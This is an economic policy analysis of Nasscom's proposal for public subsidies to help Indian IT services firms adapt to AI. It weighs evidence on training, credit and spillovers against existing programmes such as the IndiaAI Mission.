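Customers' decisions to move work in-house are also hard to separate fully from AI. Industry executives told Reuters that they were losing some work altogether, because customers use AI to do it themselves. A bank that once needed 50 more engineers to take over a system from its Indian supplier may now need 30, which makes the move easier to justify.

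Work also moves from GCCs to IT firms. TCS announced on 1 October that Best Buy, the American electronics retailer, would transfer its GCC in India to TCS. Nomura expects more such sales over the next 12 to 24 months. These sales will raise IT firms' revenue, and their headcount if the staff transfer too, but the engineers will often do the same work for the same American company as before.

These causes need different remedies. Better AI products might help a firm that is losing maintenance revenue to automation, but they would do little for one whose clients have postponed their projects until energy prices fall.

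### Nasscom's optimistic forecast

In June 2026, five months before the Budget submission became public, Nasscom said AI would strengthen the role of India's technology services sector. It expected AI to create demand for modernising old software, preparing data, managing AI agents, governance and cybersecurity, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Tech Services Sector Set To Benefit From AI Revolution*. Alongside figures for AI skills and platforms, it gave two estimates of money:

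- The sector currently earns $10–12 billion from AI services.
- Agentic AI could open up another $300–400 billion in "addressable spending" for the global technology services industry by 2030.

The first estimate is plausible. TCS, Infosys and HCLTech together reported AI revenue at an annual rate of about $6 billion in the September quarter, so the rest of the industry would need to earn $4–6 billion for it to hold. The estimated total is only 3–4% of the industry's $315 billion revenue.

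The $300–400 billion figure is much weaker evidence. Press reports of it give no method, it covers the whole world, and "addressable" means money that suppliers could compete for, not a forecast of what Indian firms will earn. By October, Business Standard had dropped that qualification and was describing the same range as the "new revenue from AI services" that companies expected by 2030.

A better argument for optimism is that clients may order more software when it gets cheaper to build. In an example from webindia123's report on Systematix, Cognizant said it had used AI to rebuild a transport management platform for the logistics firm Odyssey at a net saving of 37%. At that discount, clients would have to order 59% more projects to keep their spending unchanged. That is a lot, but many companies have old systems that they wanted to replace years ago but could not afford to. Systematix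 expects new demand to more than make up for the price cuts in the long term.

CLSA thinks this could happen by FY30. Nomura expects AI's share of revenue to rise from around 10% now to 15–20% by the end of FY28, with stronger benefits in FY29. Both are brokerage forecasts, which go out of date fast in this field. CLSA also warns that hardware and software companies may take a growing share of AI spending from services firms.

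Nasscom's optimism can be consistent with its request for aid, since a firm may have excellent prospects for 2030 and still be unable to pay for the software and training it needs in 2027. But the two conflict for firms that can borrow or use their own cash, because better prospects give those firms more reason to invest without help. The optimistic forecast therefore supports aid for small suppliers short of money better than it supports aid for TCS. The timing is also awkward, because a scheme running from April 2027 to March 2030 would cover FY28, FY29 and FY30, the years in which Nomura and CLSA expect the recovery.

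### Who carries the risk, and when the money comes in

Nasscom's second claim depends on how firms charge. Under hourly billing, the supplier gets paid within a month or two of starting work, whether or not the work is useful. The kinds of revenue Nasscom wants the scheme to support come later and put more of the risk on the supplier.

| Pricing | Who bears most of the risk | When cash arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
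| Billed time | The client, who pays for overruns. The supplier risks having idle staff. | Monthly, from the start |
| Licence | The supplier until the sale, then the client, who may have bought software that nobody uses | In one large payment, after development |
| Subscription | The supplier, because the client can cancel | In small regular payments, after development |
| Usage-based | The supplier, whose income depends on the client's volumes | Monthly after launch, often slowly at first |
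| Outcome-linked | The supplier, who does the work and may earn little if the result falls short | After both sides have measured the result |

Outcome-linked pricing is already common in some lines of business. TCS's chief executive told Reuters that about 80% of its contracts in finance, human resources and other business services now depend on measures of outcome. That is double the share in late 2023, according to a person with knowledge of the matter. These services are only one segment of TCS, and probably one where outcomes are easier to measure, since counting correctly processed invoices is simpler than agreeing on what a new software platform has achieved.

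Charging for a defined result appeals to suppliers because they can keep the gains from AI. Suppose the client in the earlier 200-engineer example pays $10 million for a defined result. If AI reduces the team to 160, the supplier's revenue stays at $10 million until the client renegotiates. If the contract splits the $2 million saving equally, revenue falls to $9 million. Cognizant's contract with Daimler Truck divides AI savings between the two companies, according to people familiar with it, although Reuters did not learn the proportions.

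The drawback is that the firm has to wait to be paid. HCLTech agreed to manage cloud systems for the German utility E.ON without payment for the first year, with later payments tied to efficiency gains and business outcomes, two people familiar with the deal told Reuters. HCLTech can afford that, but a firm with 40 engineers that put ten of them on such a contract would have to pay their salaries for a year while they brought in no income.

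Even after the wait, the client and the supplier can disagree about whether the supplier met its target. For example, a supplier might promise to cut an insurer's cost per claim by 15%, only for a flood to triple the number of complicated claims. A large exporter has the lawyers and years of data to set a fair baseline, but a small supplier may have to accept the client's numbers.

Most AI projects are still short and don't require this sort of patience. Business Standard reports that IT companies want more small, quick AI deals because these have better margins than traditional contracts. A firm can do many of them with a few trained engineers and bill for their time. It has to train the engineers first, but it doesn't have to build a product. Nasscom's claim that spending comes long before revenue applies mainly to firms that want to own and sell software, or that accept deals like the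 one with E.ON.

### When an investment breaks even

A firm that builds a product can take years to recover its investment. Suppose it spends ₹10 crore (1,000 lakh) over 18 months, then collects ₹40 lakh a month after paying for computing, support and sales. It needs 1,000 ÷ 40 = 25 months of receipts to recover what it spent, so it breaks even at month 43. A three-year scheme that began when the spending did would end at month 36, with the firm still ₹2.8 crore short.

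The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest alone:

| Change to the example | Break-even month |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43 |
| The government pays half the development cost as it arises | 31 |
| Receipts build up evenly to ₹40 lakh over the first year of sales | 49 |
| The firm borrows the money at 1% interest a month | 50 |
| Receipts reach only ₹30 lakh a month | 52 |

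A three-year scheme can still be long enough for a firm that breaks even after month 36, because the firm most needs outside money during the 18 months of development, when it has no receipts. The starting date matters more than the break-even date, since this firm would have to begin by month 18 to finish development before the scheme closed. If officials took the first year to write the rules, firms would have six months to apply and start work, unless the government agreed to keep paying after the third year for projects already under way.

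The product may also become obsolete. A tool that reads insurance claims may look impressive in 2028 but be a standard feature of a general AI model by 2030. If the firm in the example could sell its product for only two years, it would collect ₹9.6 crore, less than the ₹10 crore it spent. A dairy that builds a cheese plant also spends first and earns later, but it can be fairly confident that people will keep buying cheese long enough for it to recover its investment.

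### The cost of taking engineers off client work

The ₹10 crore excludes the income a firm loses while its staff train. An engineer who brings in $50,000 a year earns the firm about ₹4 lakh a month, at the rate of roughly ₹96 to the dollar implied by TCS's quarterly accounts. If the firm takes 20 engineers off client projects for three months, it loses 20 × 3 × ₹4 lakh = ₹2.4 crore in billing, on top of any course fees. Adding the ₹2.4 crore to the development cost delays break-even from month 43 to month 49.

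This calculation assumes that clients would have paid for all of those hours, but often they would not have. When AI cut the team in the earlier contract from 200 engineers to 160, it left 40 people without billable work. The supplier can train them without losing further revenue, so the only costs are their salaries and the course. Large firms nearly always have some staff between projects, although BNP Paribas found that utilisation, the share of staff time spent on billable work, had risen modestly in the September quarter.

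A small firm with every engineer on a client project has no such slack. It also stands to lose more when a trained person leaves. At TCS's attrition rate of 13.3% a year, two or three of the 20 newly trained engineers would leave within a year, and in a firm of 40 they might be the only ones who knew how the new product worked.

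## Should public money pay for the transition?

Nasscom says AI products and retraining cost money before they bring any in, Free Press Journal reports. That is true of ordinary investments in every industry, and firms normally get the money from their owners or from banks. A government has a reason to step in if there is a market failure, meaning that something stops firms from making investments that would be worth their cost to the country as a whole. Having to spend money before earning any doesn't establish that kind of failure.

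Nasscom comes closer to a complete argument for the AI services scheme when it discusses small providers. But that argument needs five premises, and the reports of Nasscom's submission in Free Press Journal and Business Standard contain only parts of them. Standard economic arguments can supply the rest.

| Premise | Does Nasscom state it? |
| --- | --- |
| Firms train too little because trained staff can leave for rivals | No. It mentions the difficulty of freeing staff for training, which is a different problem |
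| Small firms cannot borrow against software and skills | Partly. It says they struggle to finance AI development, but not why |
| Knowledge spreads to firms that did not pay for it | No |
| Government can direct money to spending that would not otherwise happen | No |
| The gains exceed the cost | Only in general terms: India needs stronger technology capabilities and high-skilled jobs |

Poaching, lack of credit and the spread of knowledge would each be reason enough for a subsidy, provided it changes what firms do and is worth its cost.

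### When trained staff leave

Suppose a course costs ₹7 lakh per engineer, including lost billing, and makes each engineer worth an extra ₹2.5 lakh a year for three years. The total gain is ₹7.5 lakh, so the course is worth running. But if 13% of the trained engineers leave at the end of each year, the employer collects only about ₹6.6 lakh per engineer on average. That is less than it paid, so it cancels the course, even though India would have gained from it.

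The 13% attrition rate is realistic. It is close to the rate at TCS, and the rate at Infosys was 12.7% in the year to September, according to IANS.

The economist Gary Becker gave the classic objection in *Human Capital* (1964). If a skill is useful to any employer, rivals will bid up the trained worker's pay until it matches what the worker produces. The worker then receives the whole gain from the training, so has good reason to pay for it, for instance by accepting a lower salary while training. On this view, poaching doesn't prevent any worthwhile training.

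This works badly for a new graduate who supports a family and cannot live on less. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) also pointed out in *Beyond Becker* that employers often pay trained workers less than they produce. A rival that hires such a worker keeps part of the gain from training that somebody else paid for, and neither the worker nor the first employer takes that gain into account.

The premise is sound, but at current attrition it applies only to a narrow range of courses. In the example, the employer would still run any course costing less than ₹6.6 lakh, so only courses costing between ₹6.6 lakh and ₹7.5 lakh would be lost. If 30% of the trained staff left each year, the employer would collect about ₹5.5 lakh and that range would more than double. AI specialists may well leave at about that rate, but the companies' published figures do not separate them from other staff. Attrition at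 Infosys has fallen from 14.3% a year earlier.

It also isn't obvious that taxpayers should pay to solve this problem, since the firms that gain from poaching are mostly other technology employers in India, including GCCs. *A rapid evaluation of Australia's COVID-era apprentice wage subsidy programs* (Bowers, Rehill and Slaven, 2026) lists three ways governments encourage employers to train: tax incentives, direct subsidies, and a levy that all employers in a sector pay into a common fund. Singapore has a levy of this kind, at 0.25% of each employee's pay up to a cap. A levy makes the firms that poach contribute, but it would also raise the cost of labour while clients are demanding lower prices. Nasscom has not asked for one.

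### Borrowing against software and skills

If a 40-person software firm defaults on a loan, the bank can seize little besides laptops and a half-finished program that nobody else knows how to maintain, whereas it could seize a textile mill's looms. This would explain why the small providers in Nasscom's submission cannot finance AI development even when they have a good idea.

But banks turn down bad ideas too. A refusal shows only that the bank expected to lose money, and there is little reason to think a MeitY official would judge the project better. The premise needs evidence that firms short of finance do well once they get it.

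*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) provides the best-known evidence of this. Howell studied research grants that the US Department of Energy gives to small firms under the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR). Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those above a cut-off. Howell used a method called regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below the cut-off, because the winners as a whole probably had better projects to begin with. Applicants that close in rank are likely to be very similar, so a jump in later success at the cut-off is probably an effect of the grant. Howell (2019), a report for the department, used applications and rankings from 1995 to 2013.

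Howell reported in an early draft that an early-stage grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and that more than two-thirds of the effect came within two years. According to a US National Academies review of her work, the grant also increased the firm's patents, weighted by citations from later patents, by at least 30%. Revenue and survival improved too. The effects were stronger for firms short of finance, as the premise predicts. The money was useful because it paid for a prototype. Howell found that the grant probably did not work by certifying the firm's quality to investors.

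Firms that had won the first grant could apply for a second one of about $1 million, but this larger grant did much less. It had no measurable effect except a small increase in cited patents, according to *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's own summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Nearly 40% of the first-round winners did not apply. Howell found adverse selection, meaning that the firms that did apply tended to have poorer alternatives.

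These results support the premise but carry over only partly to India. The grants paid for new energy technology, and they raised venture funding more for hardware firms than for software firms. Compared with the American grant recipients, a Pune company that builds a claims tool on another company's AI model spends less on its prototype, faces more competitors and has fewer venture investors to approach. The cost per success was high even in the United States. At $150,000 a grant and a nine-percentage-point increase in the chance of raising venture capital, the department spent about $1.7 million for each additional firm that raised it, though that figure leaves out the gains in patents and revenue.

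If firms lack only credit, though, a loan guarantee costs the government less than a grant. Suppose the government guarantees 75% of a ₹1 crore loan and one borrower in ten defaults without repaying anything. The expected cost is ₹7.5 lakh per loan, compared with ₹50 lakh for a grant that covers half the same project. Guarantees are less suited to early experiments than to products that will probably sell, because the founder of a small firm may sensibly refuse to borrow for something that will probably fail.

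### Who else benefits from the knowledge

When a firm works out how to make AI agents settle insurance claims reliably, its competitors will learn something too, because engineers change jobs, clients describe what they bought, and other firms copy the parts they can see. The firm earns nothing from what its competitors learn, so it will invest less than would be best for everyone.

Myers and Lanahan (2021) measured such spillovers from the same Department of Energy grants. They used the fact that some American states automatically top up federal grants, and that these policies have changed over time, so firms received different amounts of research money for reasons unrelated to the merit of their projects (Plausibly Exogenous 2021, *Small Grants*). They estimated that for every patent by a grant recipient, other inventors produced three more. Cohen (2026), a recent review of the American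 programme, also finds evidence of direct results and wider spillovers at the department.

Myers and Lanahan estimate that about 60% of the spillovers stayed in the United States. India might keep a smaller share, since its technology industry earns most of its revenue from exports. When competition forces an Indian exporter to pass on its savings from AI, the gain goes to its foreign customers. That benefits the world but is a weak reason to tax Indians.

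How much knowledge spreads also depends on what the firm does with the money. Developing a new method for testing AI agents is close to research, and other Indian firms could use it. Buying access to an American model and rebranding it for a client teaches other firms hardly anything. Nasscom's wording covers "technology development and commercialisation", but the spillover argument supports funding development much better than funding commercialisation.

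### Paying for what firms would do anyway

Additionality is the share of subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy. Suppose the government pays ₹100 crore to cover the full cost of a training programme, and firms would have provided 60% of that training anyway. Only ₹40 crore of the training is extra, so the government has spent ₹2.50 (100 ÷ 40) for each extra rupee of training.

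If the government pays only half the cost, each rupee of public money supports twice as much training:

| Share of training that is extra | Subsidy per extra rupee, government pays all | Subsidy per extra rupee, government pays half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | ₹1.25 | ₹0.63 |
| 40% | ₹2.50 | ₹1.25 |
| 20% | ₹5.00 | ₹2.50 |
| 10% | ₹10.00 | ₹5.00 |

Halving the subsidy cuts the public cost of each extra rupee by less than half, because a smaller subsidy changes fewer decisions. If moving from full to half funding lowers additionality from 40% to 20%, the cost per extra rupee stays at ₹2.50.

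Public funding would probably produce little additional basic AI training, because more than 2 million professionals, by Nasscom's count, acquired AI skills before the proposed scheme existed. It should make more difference for advanced training, which few of them have.

Whether a subsidy raises a firm's investment seems to depend heavily on the firm's size. *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (Bronzini and Iachini, 2014) studied a programme in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna that paid part of the cost of firms' research projects. A committee scored each proposal out of 100, and those with at least 75 points received funding. The paper compared firms just above and just below that score, in a sample of about 350 industrial firms. It found no significant increase in investment overall, but small firms increased their investment by roughly the amount of the subsidy, while larger firms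 showed no additional investment.

The Italian result is directly relevant to Nasscom's request because the programme resembled a matched grant and applied the same rules to firms of different sizes, so their responses can be compared. However, the firms were mostly manufacturers, and even the "large" ones were much smaller than TCS, which has nearly 600,000 employees. If grants changed nothing at a mid-sized Italian machinery maker, they are even less likely to change TCS's plans.

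### What the largest firms can afford

The largest Indian exporters are growing slowly but remain very profitable. The table gives July to September 2026 figures from Dhruvaraj (2026), *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs, before interest and tax.

| Firm | Operating margin | Revenue growth over a year, constant currency |
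| --- | --- | --- |
| TCS | 24% | 2.8% |
| Infosys | 21% | 1.5% |
| HCLTech | 18.2% | 2.6% |
| Wipro | 16.5% | 0.6% (IT services) |
| Tech Mahindra | 14.8% | 7.2% |

All five held or raised their margins from the previous quarter. AI has cut their costs as well as the price of their work, and HCLTech told analysts that it could "very effectively offset the AI-related deflation".

According to Prokerala, TCS made a net profit of ₹13,884 crore in the quarter and Infosys made ₹7,823 crore. TCS then declared a dividend worth ₹4,341 crore, according to Business Today's *Rs 4,341 crore dividend bonanza! TCS announces Q2 dividend* (2026). That dividend would pay to retrain about 36,000 engineers, or 6% of TCS's workforce, using the earlier estimate of about ₹12 lakh in lost billing for each engineer who trains for three months.

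India's top 16 IT services companies paid shareholders about ₹1.3 trillion (₹1.3 lakh crore) in dividends and share buybacks in FY26 (Kant, 2026, *Indian IT firms paid record Rs 1.3 trillion to shareholders in FY26*). This was 36% more than the year before and 102.2% of their combined net profit. Buybacks by Infosys (₹18,000 crore) and Wipro (₹15,000 crore) account for much of the increase. A ₹1,000 crore training scheme would cost about as much as these companies paid shareholders every three days, on average.

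Indian IT firms also have money for acquisitions, and are spending heavily on them as their organic growth weakens, according to Business Today's *How Indian tech firms are buying their way into the future* (2026).

A defender of the scheme can fairly reply that companies able to pay for the transition may still lack a reason to do so. Even a rich company loses trained staff to rivals and earns nothing when competitors copy its methods. Analysts told Kant that the high payouts partly reflected a reluctance to invest heavily in newer technologies such as AI. If firms hold back because the benefits would go to others, a subsidy could help even though they have plenty of cash.

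They may equally be holding back because they see few good projects, or because shareholders wanted cash after the companies' combined market value fell by 25% in FY26. A subsidy would then pay firms for projects they expect to lose money on, or free more cash for buybacks. The payout figures can't show which explanation is right, but the companies asking for the money should have to prove their case. Nasscom's reported submission offers no evidence that large exporters have abandoned AI projects for lack of support.

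Small providers have much less money to invest. The 40-engineer firm described earlier makes a profit of about ₹2 crore a year. Building a ₹10 crore product would take nearly five years of its profit, while TCS earns that much in about an hour and a half.

### What happened when governments paid for training

During the pandemic, Australia subsidised apprentices' wages on a very large scale. Any employer that took on an apprentice between October 2020 and June 2022 could claim half the apprentice's wages for the first year, up to A$28,000, and smaller payments in the second and third years. Bowers and his co-authors, two of them at the Australian Treasury, used data on every apprenticeship in the country to compare the number that started during the scheme with the number they would have expected without it. They also interviewed employers to explain the result.

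Apprenticeship starts rose by 70%, so for every 100 that would have begun anyway, the scheme produced another 70. If employers claimed for all 170, about 59% of them would have happened without the money, almost the same share as in the ₹2.50 example. At the maximum first-year payment, each extra apprentice would have cost about A$68,000.

Some of the extra apprentices were existing staff whom employers had moved into apprenticeships to collect the subsidy, with no intention of keeping them there once the generous payments ended. The researchers call this "sharp practice" and think it explains why cancellation rates rose by 7% outside the traditional trades. In trades such as plumbing and carpentry, cancellations fell by 0.7%.

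Australian apprentices are usually newcomers learning a recognised occupation, whereas most of the people Nasscom wants to retrain already have jobs, so the percentages may not apply to its scheme. But relabelling would be easier in an IT firm, because the firm can rename a tester an "AI quality engineer" without changing the work, and no licensing body checks the title.

Counting beneficiaries can overstate a scheme's effect, as an earlier scheme for regional Australia shows. It spent A$120 million and supported 2,715 new apprenticeships in 2019, but total apprenticeship starts in those regions rose by only 523. Since the total had been falling slightly, perhaps a quarter of the supported apprenticeships would not have started without the scheme. This estimate is crude because the original evaluation did not estimate how many would have started anyway.

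Results from other countries vary. In their literature review, Bowers and colleagues describe a German subsidy for hiring disadvantaged school-leavers that hardly affected hiring and mostly benefited employers who had already hired them. A Czech programme of subsidised traineeships reduced youth unemployment, but there were signs that the trainees displaced regular employees.

Firms may also postpone training they already planned so that they can claim the subsidy. In 1998 the Netherlands gave employers an extra tax deduction for training staff aged 40 or over. *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training* (Leuven and Oosterbeek, 2004) compared workers just above and just below that age. The older group was 15–20% more likely to receive training, mainly because employers were postponing courses until staff turned 40. If Sitharaman announced the AI services scheme in February 2027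 and applications opened a year later, Indian firms would have the same reason to wait.

### Advice and shared equipment

Nasscom also suggested specialist support and shared technical facilities for small providers. Good evidence from another Indian industry shows that advice can be valuable. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom and co-authors (2013) ran a randomised experiment with 17 textile firms near Mumbai that owned 28 plants. Some plants received five months of free help from management consultants, while the comparison plants received only a one-month diagnosis. Productivity in the plants that got the full help rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants.

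The owners could have paid for the advice themselves, since their firms were not tiny and the practices were profitable. They hadn't done so mainly because they didn't know about the practices or didn't believe they would work. Public money can therefore help a firm that has enough cash but lacks information. This reasoning applies to a small provider that has never built a subscription product, but it is hard to apply to Infosys, which sells AI advice to other companies.

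The experiment was small, and its consultants taught methods that factories elsewhere had used for decades, such as regular maintenance and tidy inventories. Good practice for AI agents changes every few months, so an adviser's knowledge soon goes out of date.

Other governments already support shared equipment. The European Union's AI Factories give firms access to supercomputers and related services, and in 2024 Japan subsidised projects to expand the computing resources available for AI development, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes. That paper uses a mathematical model to analyse who gains when a government subsidises each unit of AI use by firms that build on another developer's AI model. That developer can respond by raising its fee.

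Suppose a small Indian firm pays an American developer ₹100 to use a model, and the government reimburses ₹30. If the developer then raises the fee for the same use to ₹120, the firm's net cost falls only to ₹90. The firm gets ₹10 of the subsidy and the developer gets ₹20. Developers are unlikely to change their worldwide prices because of one Indian scheme for small firms, but they could withdraw a discount for India. If the government pays for engineers' time or training instead, much less of the subsidy goes to developers.

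### Do the gains exceed the cost?

When a subsidy pays for something a firm would have done anyway, it transfers money from taxpayers to the firm's owners, some of whom live abroad. The loss to the economy as a whole comes from the taxes that fund the subsidy, which discourage some work and investment.

Suppose each rupee of extra training brings India ₹1.50 in benefits, and each rupee of tax causes 30 paise of harm. A ₹100 crore programme with 40% additionality produces ₹40 crore of extra training, for a net gain of ₹20 crore. Raising the ₹100 crore does ₹30 crore of harm, so India would be better off without the programme. The programme breaks even at 60% additionality and is worthwhile at 80%, where the net gain from the training is ₹40 crore.

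Both assumptions are guesses, and changing either would change the break-even point. If each rupee of training produced ₹2 of benefit, 30% additionality would be enough to break even. But Nasscom's case, as reported, includes no estimate of benefits, costs or additionality, so the last premise remains unproved. The premise is most plausible for small firms doing something new to them, and least plausible for large exporters, because public money would mostly replace what they would have spent themselves.

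### A scheme that fits the evidence

The evidence favours small, competitive grants to small firms. A first grant the size of those Howell studied would be about ₹1.4 crore, so ₹500 crore would fund roughly 350. Larger follow-on grants had little effect in her study, and a firm whose prototype finds paying customers should be able to seek private money.

The limit on firm size has to cover the whole corporate group and count exports, or a large exporter could apply through a small subsidiary. Singapore's Productivity Solutions Grant, which pays up to half the cost of approved software, is open to firms whose group has no more than S$100 million in annual sales or no more than 200 employees.

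Matched funding makes applicants risk their own resources, which discourages frivolous projects. It also excludes firms without cash, which are the firms the credit argument is about. The government could let them meet their half with their engineers' salaries, checked against payroll records, instead of cash.

Payment on results has a similar drawback. It would have prevented some of the misuse of subsidies in Australia, but employers there valued early payments because apprentices are least productive at the start. Splitting the payment is a reasonable compromise for training. The firm might receive half when an engineer leaves billable work for a course, and the rest once the engineer has passed an outside assessment and spent six months in a different job. The assessment matters because a firm could easily change an engineer's job title without retraining them.

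The government could also pay only for training above a firm's average for the previous two years. This would cut the subsidy for courses that firms already run. If the average covered only the period before the announcement, firms would gain nothing by postponing courses. Small firms with no training records would need a simpler rule.

Large exporters should get no grants, but they could use shared facilities at full cost. If Nasscom believes that poaching keeps these firms from training enough people, the industry could finance a common training fund itself. One per cent of what the 16 largest firms paid their shareholders in FY26 would have come to ₹1,300 crore.

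Howell's study was possible only because American officials kept the rankings of losing applicants as well as winners. MeitY could do the same from the first round at almost no cost. Researchers could then compare firms on either side of the cut-off before the government decided whether to extend the scheme beyond its "initial" three years.

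## Government AI and training programmes that already exist

India already spends public money on AI computing, AI start-ups and technology courses, and part of the AI services scheme would duplicate that spending. But the existing programmes do little for an established services firm that builds a product on somebody else's AI model. None of the main ones replaces the income a firm loses when its engineers leave client work to retrain.

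### The IndiaAI Mission

The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, in March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,372 crore over five years. Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Mission* gives the split between components, taken from a minister's reply to Parliament. The targets below come from *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a review of MeitY's budget by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology.

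| Component | Outlay (₹ crore) | Main target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | 4,563 | At least 10,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models |
| Innovation centre | 1,971 | 15–20 Indian AI models |
| Start-up financing | 1,943 | 1,050 AI and deep-tech start-ups |
| FutureSkills | 883 | Support for 13,500 students, and 570 laboratories |
| Application development | 689 | 25 projects on public-sector problems |
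| Datasets | 200 | A common platform for government data |
| Safety and overheads | 123 | An AI Safety Institute and testing tools |

Computing and the innovation centre take 63% of the Mission's money, so it mainly helps people who train AI models. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, the general-purpose models that other developers build on, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Twelve are large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, and eight are small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property. One developer, Sarvam AI, has released two models.

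The government had also approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, totalling 93.18 lakh GPU-hours. That averages about 39,000 hours per project, or between four and five GPUs running for a year. A company that trains its own medical model could make good use of that, but a Pune firm whose insurance-claims tool relies on an American model needs GPUs much less, because most of its development cost is engineers' pay.

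Official statements about the number of GPUs are confusing. Lokmat Times' *Over Rs 10,300 crore allocated for IndiaAI Mission, 38,000 GPUs deployed* (2025) puts the total at 38,000, nearly four times the target of 10,000. Less than three months later, ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026) reported that members of the parliamentary committee were worried about delays in procuring the 10,000. The higher figure probably counts chips that private companies own and rent out through the Mission. Fifteen such companies had joined by August 2026.

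The start-up money is closest to the small grants with the strongest economic evidence. Divided equally among 1,050 start-ups, it would give each about ₹1.85 crore, slightly more than the first grants in Howell's study. But India's official definition of a start-up has an age limit, so a 40-person services firm founded in 2005 would normally not qualify, even if its product were new.

### Why the Mission has spent so little

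| Year | Original budget (₹ crore) | Revised budget | Spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024-25 | 552 | 173 | 19 |
| 2025-26 | 2,000 | 800 | 257 by 31 December 2025 |

MeitY told the committee that it spent the early phase setting up institutions, consulting interested groups and writing guidelines. By the end of December 2025, almost 22 months after approval, MeitY had spent ₹276 crore, or 2.7% of the five-year outlay. A three-year scheme would be more than half over after the same amount of time.

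Slow spending also affects later budgets, because the finance ministry considers past expenditure when it sets allocations. For 2026-27 MeitY asked for ₹2,000 crore for the Mission and received ₹1,000 crore. The revised budget for the year before was ₹800 crore, and MeitY had spent less than a third of it with three months left. Ankush Sabharwal, who runs the AI company CoRover, argues in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* that the new allocation is still an increase, because the government spent only about ₹800 crore the year before. The increase over actual spending is larger than he suggests, unless MeitY spent most of the money in the last three months.

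If MeitY spends the full revised budget for 2025-26 and the full allocation for 2026-27, it will have used about ₹1,820 crore by March 2027. That would leave more than ₹8,500 crore of the approved outlay for the Mission's last two years, so the Cabinet could add small services firms to the Mission instead of creating a separate scheme. Parliament would still have to vote the money each year, but MeitY would already have the staff and many of the procedures. Nasscom's members might get their money sooner this way, though Nasscom itself might get less publicity.

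### A small scheme for the IT industry

MeitY already has a scheme, Promotion of IT and ITeS Industries, for Nasscom's industry. ITeS means IT-enabled services, such as payroll processing. The scheme received ₹90 crore in the 2026-27 Budget, about 0.4% of MeitY's total and down from ₹130 crore a year earlier. Most of the activities MeitY lists are for start-ups. MeitY aims to support 200 of them in 2026-27 through incubators, mentoring and help finding funding. It also wants to take small IT companies to international events.

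The scheme came close to including something like Nasscom's proposal. When the committee asked why MeitY had cut the 2025-26 budget to ₹91 crore, officials named several projects still waiting for approval. One was for "enhancing technology and AI transformation" in regional IT and services hubs. An internal working group had already recommended these projects, but consultations and revisions took too long. The plans for 2026-27 include a similar project for the same hubs, with "knowledge" in place of "AI transformation", though the change may only be loose drafting.

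In 2024-25 MeitY spent ₹59 crore on this scheme, less than half of the revised budget. Officials could not approve projects fast enough to spend the rest. A much larger scheme would add work to the same approval process.

### The ₹1 lakh crore research fund

The Research, Development and Innovation (RDI) fund is almost ten times the size of the IndiaAI Mission. The Cabinet approved it in July 2025 to encourage private companies to do more research. It provides equity and long-term loans at low or no interest for technology that has passed the earliest stages of research. The Anusandhan National Research Foundation (ANRF), a public research funder, passes the money to professional fund managers, who choose the projects.

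A loan of this kind could suit a firm with a good product and a long wait for revenue. The firm in the earlier ₹10 crore example would break even seven months sooner with an interest-free loan than with one at 1% a month. A small grant would still suit the firm better for a risky first experiment.

The firm would also have to convince a fund manager that its work was research. NITI Aayog's roadmap proposes defining research in technology services as work that faces genuine technical uncertainty and produces something reusable. The definition excludes projects for a single client, routine engineering and the deployment of existing AI tools. The fund doesn't have to use this definition, but a manager could reasonably apply a similar one.

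NITI Aayog suggests that large IT companies invest their own money alongside the RDI fund and lend technical experts to the projects. It also wants Nasscom to work out with ANRF how the industry should take part. A company like TCS would then help fund Indian research, a role that fits its finances better than receiving a subsidy.

### FutureSkills Prime

FutureSkills Prime is an online training platform that MeitY runs with Nasscom. It offers more than 500 courses in subjects such as AI, cybersecurity and data analysis, according to IANS's *FutureSkills PRIME benefits over 15.78 lakh candidates in IT sector*. It is separate from the FutureSkills component of the IndiaAI Mission, which supports university students.

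Lokmat Times (2024) reported that the platform had 18.56 lakh sign-ups and 3.37 lakh course completions in July 2024. It has since passed 34 lakh registrations, 23 lakh people enrolled or trained, and 13 lakh completions or certificates, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Records 6,339 Enrolments Under FutureSkills PRIME, 3,630 Certified*. The government raised its allocation from ₹56 crore in 2024-25 to ₹98 crore in 2025-26 and ₹137 crore in 2026-27.

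These courses are cheap. The allocations for 2024-25 and 2025-26 come to about ₹1,600 for each completion added since July 2024, although the periods do not match exactly. That pays for access to online lessons, with little supervision and no compensation for the employer, which loses around ₹12 lakh in billing when an engineer trains for three months.

The platform also seems to reach students and job-seekers more than engineers at IT companies. Kashmir Life reports that more than 86% of beneficiaries come from smaller cities. Indian Infrastructure's *Andhra Pradesh leads nation in AI and big data certifications* lists 108,895 AI and big data certificates over three years in Andhra Pradesh, but only 34,790 in Karnataka, which includes Bengaluru. If working engineers were the main users, Karnataka would probably have far more. Colleges in Andhra Pradesh may have enrolled whole classes.

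The number of certificates issued doesn't show whether learners found jobs, kept them or moved into AI work, although the programme's full name includes "employability". MeitY should measure these outcomes before paying for another million certificates. It could match learners against payroll records a year later and compare them with similar people who had not taken the courses.

Nasscom's part in the platform gives it useful experience and a conflict of interest. It knows which courses people abandon and what employers think of the certificates. Its sector skills council also helps to set the industry's training standards. If the AI services scheme paid for training, Nasscom could propose the programme, help to design it, set its standards and run the courses, so an independent assessor would be a sensible precaution.

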